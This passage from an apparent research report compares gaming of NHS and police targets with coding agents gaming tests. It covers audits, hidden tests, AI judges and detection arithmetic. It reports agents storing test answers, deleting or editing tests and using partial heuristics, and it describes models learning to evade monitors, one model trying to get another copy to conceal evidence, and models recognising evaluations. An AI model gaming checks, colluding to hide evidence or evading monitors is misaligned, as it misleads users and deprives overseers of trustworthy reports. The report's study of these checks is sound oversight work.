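Honest attempts that pass one time in ten earn an average of 0.1, so training would suppress obvious special-casing and reinforce the disguised kind, even though no one had planned a deception. METR warned of this in 2025, citing experiments in which models under strong pressure learned to evade a monitor. It suggested using the monitor to find and fix faults in the scoring instead of punishing the model. The review of the ambulance clock similarly removed an opportunity for gaming by starting the clock when a call reached the control room.

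Penalties also make later evidence harder to interpret. In its 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, partly because OpenAI had not trained it to keep signs of misbehaviour out of its written reasoning. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An inspector who found no spike in ambulance response times after the gaming was first exposed had the same problem, because staff might have stopped gaming or started reclassifying calls instead.

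A warning given during a task is closer to a sanction, because the model can take it into account. The evidence on whether warnings work is mixed. METR tried several ways of telling o3 to solve a task as intended, and o3 still planned to game it in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 gamed it in 14 of 20 attempts. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, a participant repeated the experiment and added a line saying that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification. Gaming fell from ten runs out of ten to three. In Ozer and Nti's larger experiment, a notice that a human auditor would review every change to a file had no statistically significant effect after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

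An agent has no job or reputation to lose. If such a warning works, it is because the model learned in training to respond to that kind of wording, so a small change in wording may matter more than the size of the threat.

### Where responsibility lies

Junior staff who follow an incorrect procedure bear less responsibility than whoever devised it. Senior managers are usually freer to refuse, even under pressure. Whistle-blowers exposed inaccurate ambulance times, and St George's suspended its own transplant operations. The threat of dismissal for refusing is a reason to judge a manager less harshly, but a manager who knowingly enters a false time has still made a choice.

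Some of the responsibility belongs to the people who set the targets. Bevan and Hood say the government chose to ignore the problems of measurement and gaming. They suggest a suspicious reader could see the lack of auditing as deliberate, because a government that publicises improved figures has little reason to look for faults in them.

The developers of a coding agent have more control than any minister had over a hospital. They choose the tests and the reward, can inspect thousands of attempts, and shape the model's tendencies. They may not foresee a particular trick the first time, but if they keep rewarding special-casing after reviewers have found it in the training records, they are choosing to do so. When a model writes that users would object to what it is doing, that helps developers diagnose the fault, but the company is still responsible for it.

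Users and the people who build the software around the agent have a smaller share of the responsibility. A user gives the agent a poor target by saying that work will be accepted only when every test passes and then never reading the code. The outer program in SpecBench that chose the table of stored answers had no intentions, but the people who wrote its selection rule could have changed that rule.

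## Audits and unannounced inspections compared with hidden tests

A minister or a developer can change a badly designed target only after finding out that somebody is gaming it. One way to find out is to audit the record, by comparing the reported result with the documents behind it. Another is to turn up without warning and watch the work. Controllers can also measure something that they haven't disclosed in advance. Each check has a coding counterpart:

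| Check | In public services | For coding agents | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the record | Comparing reported waits with patients' files | Reading the finished code and any changes to the tests | Work that left no record |
| Observing without warning | Visiting a ward or a police station unannounced | Monitoring the agent's commands and written reasoning | Whatever happens when nobody is watching |
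| Measuring something undisclosed | Surveying patients whom the hospital didn't choose | Running held-out tests | Faults outside the chosen sample |

The comparison is weakest for audits because a patient's file only describes the care, and staff may have filled it in wrongly, while a program's code is the product itself. A reviewer who opens a special-cased function can therefore see the special case.

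### The spot checks of 2002

Between June and November 2002 the Audit Commission, which audited health service spending in England, checked waiting-list figures at 41 hospital trusts. Bevan and Hood report that it found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. The Independent's *Waiting list figures fixed in bid to hit NHS targets* put the number with errors at 22. The newspaper may have added the three deliberate cases to the 19.

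On Bevan and Hood's figures, there were about six trusts with errors for each one where auditors could show intent. Digital Health's *Poor IT Systems Contributing to NHS Waiting List Errors* (2003) reports that the commission identified computer problems as a possible contributor to misreporting at more than half the sites. Auditors can prove that a date in a file is wrong, but they need a witness, an email or a consistent pattern to prove that someone entered it wrongly on purpose. The three trusts where they could show intent are therefore a minimum. If the commission had picked trusts that already looked suspicious, the proportion with proven intent could still be too high for the country as a whole.

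The Department of Health had asked for the checks. In July 2003 the health minister John Hutton said this was to improve the data and to reassure the public that published waiting times were sound (Hansard, 2003). The second aim gave the department an interest in a favourable result, but the audit still had consequences. The three trusts commissioned outside reviews, and Digital Health mentions chief executives who lost their jobs for manipulating the lists.

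Checking figures from a desk is much cheaper than sending auditors, but it finds less. The National Audit Office later examined NHS England's routine checks on waiting-time data. These could pick up inconsistent figures or a sudden break with a trust's past performance. A trust that has misreported its waits in the same way for three years would show no such break. Without independent validation of the data, the checks could not detect the kinds of error that the National Audit Office's auditors had found in patients' records.

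### The "audit hole" and the case for random checks

Bevan and Hood call the lack of an audit of the star-rating data an "audit hole". Washington's police had a similar gap after their review unit closed in 2013. England had many health care regulators, and Bevan and Hood cite a count of nearly 20 besides the main ones. They recommend a body devoted to performance data, an idea they take from Robert Behn, an American scholar of public management.

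The gap in auditing was widening when the paper was written. The system that replaced the star ratings relied on self-assessment and existing data, with fewer site visits. Responsibility for auditing the data was also moving to an inspectorate that had no staff in hospitals.

In July 2003 a committee of MPs wanted independent auditors to check whether the government was meeting its targets. *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (Public Finance, 2003) reports that the National Audit Office said covering every ministry would be a "major undertaking" and impossible within its budget. There were 123 headline targets at the time, and departments had set many more for local services. The auditors planned to start by examining how departments collected their data.

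Random checks can provide more deterrence on a small budget. Bevan and Hood argue that publishing exactly what will be measured, how and when almost invites gaming. They propose that the government publish the general standards and the procedure for choosing checks beforehand, and the details of each check only afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on or what speed sets them off.

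Bevan and Hood also want people to visit. Much of the evidence about queueing ambulances and hallway trolleys came from inspectors' visits. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, which found that staff usually gave visiting inspectors a useful tip-off. At Bristol Royal Infirmary, where children were dying after heart surgery, some staff were distressed about what was happening and might have told a visitor about concerns that they could not record in a waiting-time return.

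### Surprise inspections of the police

In 2015 the police inspectorate announced a programme close to what Bevan and Hood had recommended. On 6 November Sir Thomas Winsor, the chief inspector, wrote to all chief constables that future inspections of crime recording would be unannounced. Police Professional's *Sir Thomas Winsor* (2015) quotes the letter. Inspectors would visit every force, including those that had done well in 2014, and would explain what they needed when they arrived. BBC's *Police face unannounced crime recording inspections* reported that this had not been done before. The inspectorate normally arranged its visits several weeks ahead, except for those to police cells.

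The police inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, ran separate crime-data inspections from 2016 to 2020 and then made them part of its regular ones. HMICFRS's *Crime data integrity programme (crime recording inspections)* gives a total of 55 inspections and follow-up reviews but doesn't call them unannounced. Each included a self-assessment by the force and a survey of its staff, so the force would have known about the inspection before it ended.

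Better evidence comes from a force that was inspected. In *Crime Data Integrity Inspection 2018*, Froggatt (2018) told Nottinghamshire Police's scrutiny panel that the force's inspection on 30 April was part of an "unannounced programme". Together with Winsor's letter, this makes it likely that inspectors generally arrived without warning. It doesn't establish this for all 55, and a force with poor results could easily have foreseen a follow-up review.

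The lack of notice probably mattered less than it seems. In Nottinghamshire the inspectors audited reports of crime from August 2017 to January 2018. A few weeks' notice in April would have come too late for officers to handle those reports properly the first time, though it might have let the force add missing records or coach staff for their interviews. The audit depended more on officers not having known the previous autumn which months the inspectors would choose. Winsor wrote that the only preparation a force needed was to record crime well all the time.

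Froggatt reports that the inspectors audited 1,352 reports of crime and estimated that the force recorded 87.3 per cent of them, plus or minus 1.8 points. The rate was 94.4 per cent for sexual offences and 82.7 per cent for violence. The inspectors often attributed the failures to officers not understanding the rules. All 16 cancellations of rape records they reviewed were correct, whereas nationally in 2014 about one in five had been wrong.

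Humpherson told the chief inspector that his inspections had been instrumental in the improvement in police recording since 2014. The timing fits an effect of inspection in general better than an effect of surprise. Recording had already improved by 2013/14, before any of the unannounced visits, and Kent's improvement followed a report that its own police and crime commissioner had requested. But the effect of inspection is hard to isolate, because public criticism, new training and new checking teams arrived at about the same time, and some of these were responses to inspection. Inspectors also visited every force, which left no uninspected group for comparison.

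### Two studies of hospital inspections

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) tested the value of surprise more directly in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, a randomised trial of accreditation visits at 23 Danish public hospitals. Twelve hospitals were not warned of the visit and 11 were. Surveyors judged them on 113 indicators and made 16,202 usable measurements.

The rate of non-compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower at unannounced visits than at announced ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. If hospitals had tidied up before announced visits, the unannounced ones should have found more failures, so a large benefit from surprise is unlikely, at least in that system. However, the hospitals had agreed to take part, and some accreditation standards concern organisation and routines that managers can't put right in a few weeks.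 A warning would help a hospital much more with problems it can fix in an afternoon, such as a cluttered corridor.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined deaths among older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, around 1,984 unannounced inspections between 2008 and 2012. Of the patients admitted in an inspection week, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one death in 800 admissions. In major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

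Hospitals couldn't choose the inspection week, so their patients should have been much the same as in other weeks. The most likely explanation is that staff took more care while inspectors were there. If so, even unannounced inspections don't show how a hospital runs in an ordinary week. The effect is small and its lower bound is close to zero (0.01 points), so this one study is only limited evidence.

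Monitoring software can record every command a coding agent runs in every task without changing what the agent sees. Unlike a hospital with an inspection week, the agent has no distinct period in which to behave better than usual. This advantage lasts only while the agent doesn't suspect that somebody is reading the records.

### EvilGenie: hidden tests against an AI judge

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, November 2025, revised May 2026) compared several checks on the same programs. Its benchmark has 154 hard programming puzzles. The agent has ten minutes for each and a folder of four files it can read and edit: the problem, a blank solution, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The researchers hold back a random 30 per cent of the original tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

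They looked for gaming by running the held-out tests, by checking whether the agent had changed the test files, and by asking language models to judge the final code. People then reviewed whatever these methods flagged. On the 145 puzzles with sound tests, the three commercial agents produced these results:

| Result | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
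| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored answers to the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Outright gaming was rare, with five cases in 435 attempts. The heuristics are harder to classify. One kind searches properly when the input is small but returns 0 when it is large, because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned but don't call it reward hacking, since it could be the agent's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve. Gemini's deletions look harmless, because it deleted the file after its correct program had passed, apparently to tidy up.

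The other nine puzzles had faulty tests, for example tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex stored answers in four of these, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. Nine puzzles are too few to rank the agents, but the contrast with the sound puzzles agrees with the experiments on impossible tests. The researchers also ran ten models, some newer, in a common framework. They found no clear trend over time, although the rate fell across Anthropic's reasoning models. They can't rule out that newer models game harder tasks instead.

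On the sound puzzles, nine programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Two contained stored answers, three used heuristics, and the other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three more of Claude Code's heuristics passed both the visible and the held-out tests.

The best AI judges did better. GPT-5 read only the problem and the final code. On Codex's and Claude Code's solutions to the puzzles that were sound, it made one known mistake, when it took a legitimate solution for a heuristic. It could also spot stored answers in programs that failed the visible tests, where held-out tests don't help. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added very little to the judge.

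That conclusion depends on what the check is for. A researcher who wants to count every attempt at gaming should use the judge. A developer who only wants to know whether a pass is genuine would have done reasonably well with the held-out tests, which caught both programs that had passed by storing answers. Of the other three gaming cases, two failed the visible tests anyway and one had correct code.

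The judge may also be less accurate than its record suggests. People reviewed the flagged programs but only spot-checked the rest, so a dishonest program that passed the tests without being flagged would usually have counted as honest. The study also used short puzzles, which are easy to read. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with AI judges, particularly on large software projects.

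### Why SpecBench's hidden tests revealed more

EvilGenie's held-out tests came from the same pool as its visible ones, so a heuristic that passed the visible tests usually passed the held-out ones too. If a heuristic fails one in ten of the tests in the pool, ten held-out tests have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching it. If it fails only one in a hundred, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the original test suites may explain their result.

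SpecBench's held-out tests combined features, so they could expose weaknesses that any number of extra tests of single features would have missed.

Hospital auditors face the same choice between sampling a measure again and checking a different one. An auditor who takes a second random week of waiting times for new patients will learn whether the first week was typical. Knowing what else to ask about takes more thought than drawing another sample. At Bristol Eye Hospital, somebody had to ask about follow-up appointments to find what went wrong.

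Hidden tests also need auditing. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, re-examined 4,487 runs by recent models that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. They judged that 34.4 per cent broke a requirement of the task, whether through honest oversight or gaming. The rate was no lower on the benchmark with a hidden set of checks, where 15 of 28 passing runs broke a requirement. An AI model did the auditing, so some of its verdicts may be wrong, but each rests on a new test that the reference solution passes and the agent's program fails.

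Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, searched for weaknesses in the evaluations instead of the programs and found 219 across ten well-known benchmarks. Keeping a test secret does little good if the system that reports the score is unsound. Similarly, the Audit Commission found unreliable computer systems in half the hospitals it visited, so a figure should not be trusted just because a computer produced it.

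### When to disclose what will be tested

Secrecy isn't always the better policy. The economist Edward Lazear explained why in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), using the example of police who want to stop drivers from speeding.

Suppose ten officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road. Speeding is worth 1 to a driver on each mile, and the fine is 5. If the police announce where the officers are, drivers slow down on those ten miles and speed on the other 90. If the police keep the locations secret, a driver has a one in ten chance of a fine on any mile. The expected fine is 0.5, which is less than speeding is worth, so drivers speed on all 100 miles and announcing is better. If the fine is 20 instead, the expected fine under secrecy is 2 and drivers slow down everywhere, whereas with an announcement they would still slow down on only ten miles.

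So the police should announce their checks when officers are few or fines are low, and keep them secret when checks are common or penalties are heavy. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning very hard may give up if the exam could cover anything, so it is better to tell them what it will cover so that they at least learn that. Students who learn easily will study more widely if they aren't told.

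Lazear's case for disclosure is a serious argument for published hospital targets. With few auditors and thousands of things to check, a secret target might have improved nothing, while the published ones got many people treated sooner. But Lazear's drivers actually slow down on the watched road, whereas a hospital that knows what the inspectors will measure also knows which records to alter. His case is weaker where the people being measured also control the records, unless somebody audits the records.

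It is usually worth hiding some tests from coding agents, since the tests take little effort to run. Hiding all of them would be a mistake, because agents solve fewer problems honestly when they can't see any tests.

### How likely detection has to be

The following arithmetic, invented for this report, applies similar reasoning to gaming. Honest work succeeds with probability *h* and pays 1 when it does. Gaming always appears to succeed. It pays 1 if nobody detects it and costs *L* if somebody does. If the probability of detection is *d*, the average payoffs are

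honest work: *h*

gaming: (1 − *d*) − *dL* = 1 − *d*(1 + *L*)

Gaming pays better when

*d* < (1 − *h*) ÷ (1 + *L*)

| Penalty if caught (*L*) | Limit when honest work succeeds 30% of the time | Limit when it succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

When *L* = 0, a detected false pass doesn't count, but there is no further penalty, which is roughly what happens when a program fails a held-out test. On hard tasks, a developer would then have to detect 70 per cent of gaming to make honesty the better strategy. The required detection rate falls if the penalty is heavier or if honest success is more likely, for instance because the hospital has more beds or the agent has an easier problem.

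The same limit determines whether reinforcement learning favours gaming on average, but nobody has to calculate it because training responds directly to the rewards. In the earlier example of a training monitor, *h* was 0.1 and *L* was 1, which gives a limit of 0.45. The monitor's detection rate was above this for obvious special cases (0.8) and well below it for disguised ones (0.1).

Police audits are a poor way to deter individual officers. The inspectors' figures for Nottinghamshire imply about 109,000 reports of crime a year, so the 1,352 reports audited from a six-month period were about one in 40. If the sample was spread evenly, an auditor had a 2.5 per cent chance of looking at any one robbery that an officer wrongly left unrecorded in that period. With *h* at 0.3, the penalty would have to be more than 27 times the reward to deter the officer. The same audit could measure the whole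 force's recording rate to within two percentage points, so such audits put more pressure on chief constables than on constables. A developer can run held-out tests on every program, so the probability of detecting special-casing depends only on how good the tests are.

Very heavy penalties also harm honest people, because checks sometimes condemn them by mistake. If a check wrongly condemns a share *f* of honest successes, the limit rises to (1 − *h*) ÷ (1 + *L*) + *hf*. With *h* = 0.9, *L* = 6 and *f* = 0.1, it rises from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. With the same *f*, honest work loses on average if the penalty is above 9. Four of the nine programs that EvilGenie's held-out tests flagged on sound puzzles were honest, so a failed hidden test is a good reason to read the code but not to impose a severe penalty.

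### Leaks, recognition and fairness

Hidden tests don't always remain an independent check. When a benchmark uses published software, the fix may be in a model's training data, and OpenAI has found models recalling fixes from memory. A subtler problem arises when developers use held-out tests to calculate the reward. The agent never sees these tests during a task, but over thousands of attempts training favours whatever passes them, including special cases that happen to work. Choosing the best of many models by their held-out scores has a milder version of the same effect. For an independent check, developers need another set of tests that they use for neither training nor model selection.

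Details of what inspections check also leak. Once the police inspectorate had published its first few reports, forces that had not yet been inspected could read what its auditors looked for. This did little harm because the recording rules were already public and the way to prepare was to follow them.

Models may also recognise an evaluation and behave differently. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Newer models may be better at it. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but developers have since reported models that reason about graders unprompted.

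An evaluation could overstate or understate how much a model games real work. The model may game a coding task more than a customer's work if the task looks like a scored contest, and less if it looks like a test of honesty. It helps to use tasks that look like real work and, where users permit it, to check samples of actual use.

People can also evade checks they know about. The inquiry into Harold Shipman's murders recommended statistical monitoring of deaths in general practices. Applied to past data, the method would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood think it would probably have failed if he had known about it, because he would have kept his murders below the published threshold. They also expect it would have put many innocent GPs under suspicion.

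Secrecy raises a question of fairness for people that hardly arises for programs. A hospital manager who loses a job over an undisclosed standard has a legitimate complaint. Bevan and Hood answer that randomness conflicts only with a very broad idea of transparency. The rules of a lottery can be completely public without revealing the numbers beforehand. This is a good defence of secret dates and samples, but a much weaker defence of secret standards. Nottinghamshire Police didn't know when inspectors would come or which months they would audit, but its officers could always read the recording rules.

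For a coding agent, the specification plays the role of the published rules. A held-out test that combines two features is fair if the specification requires them to work together, but a test is unfair if it requires a function name the specification never mentions. With unfair tests, a user may reject a good program, and in training the model learns to guess what the tests check for.
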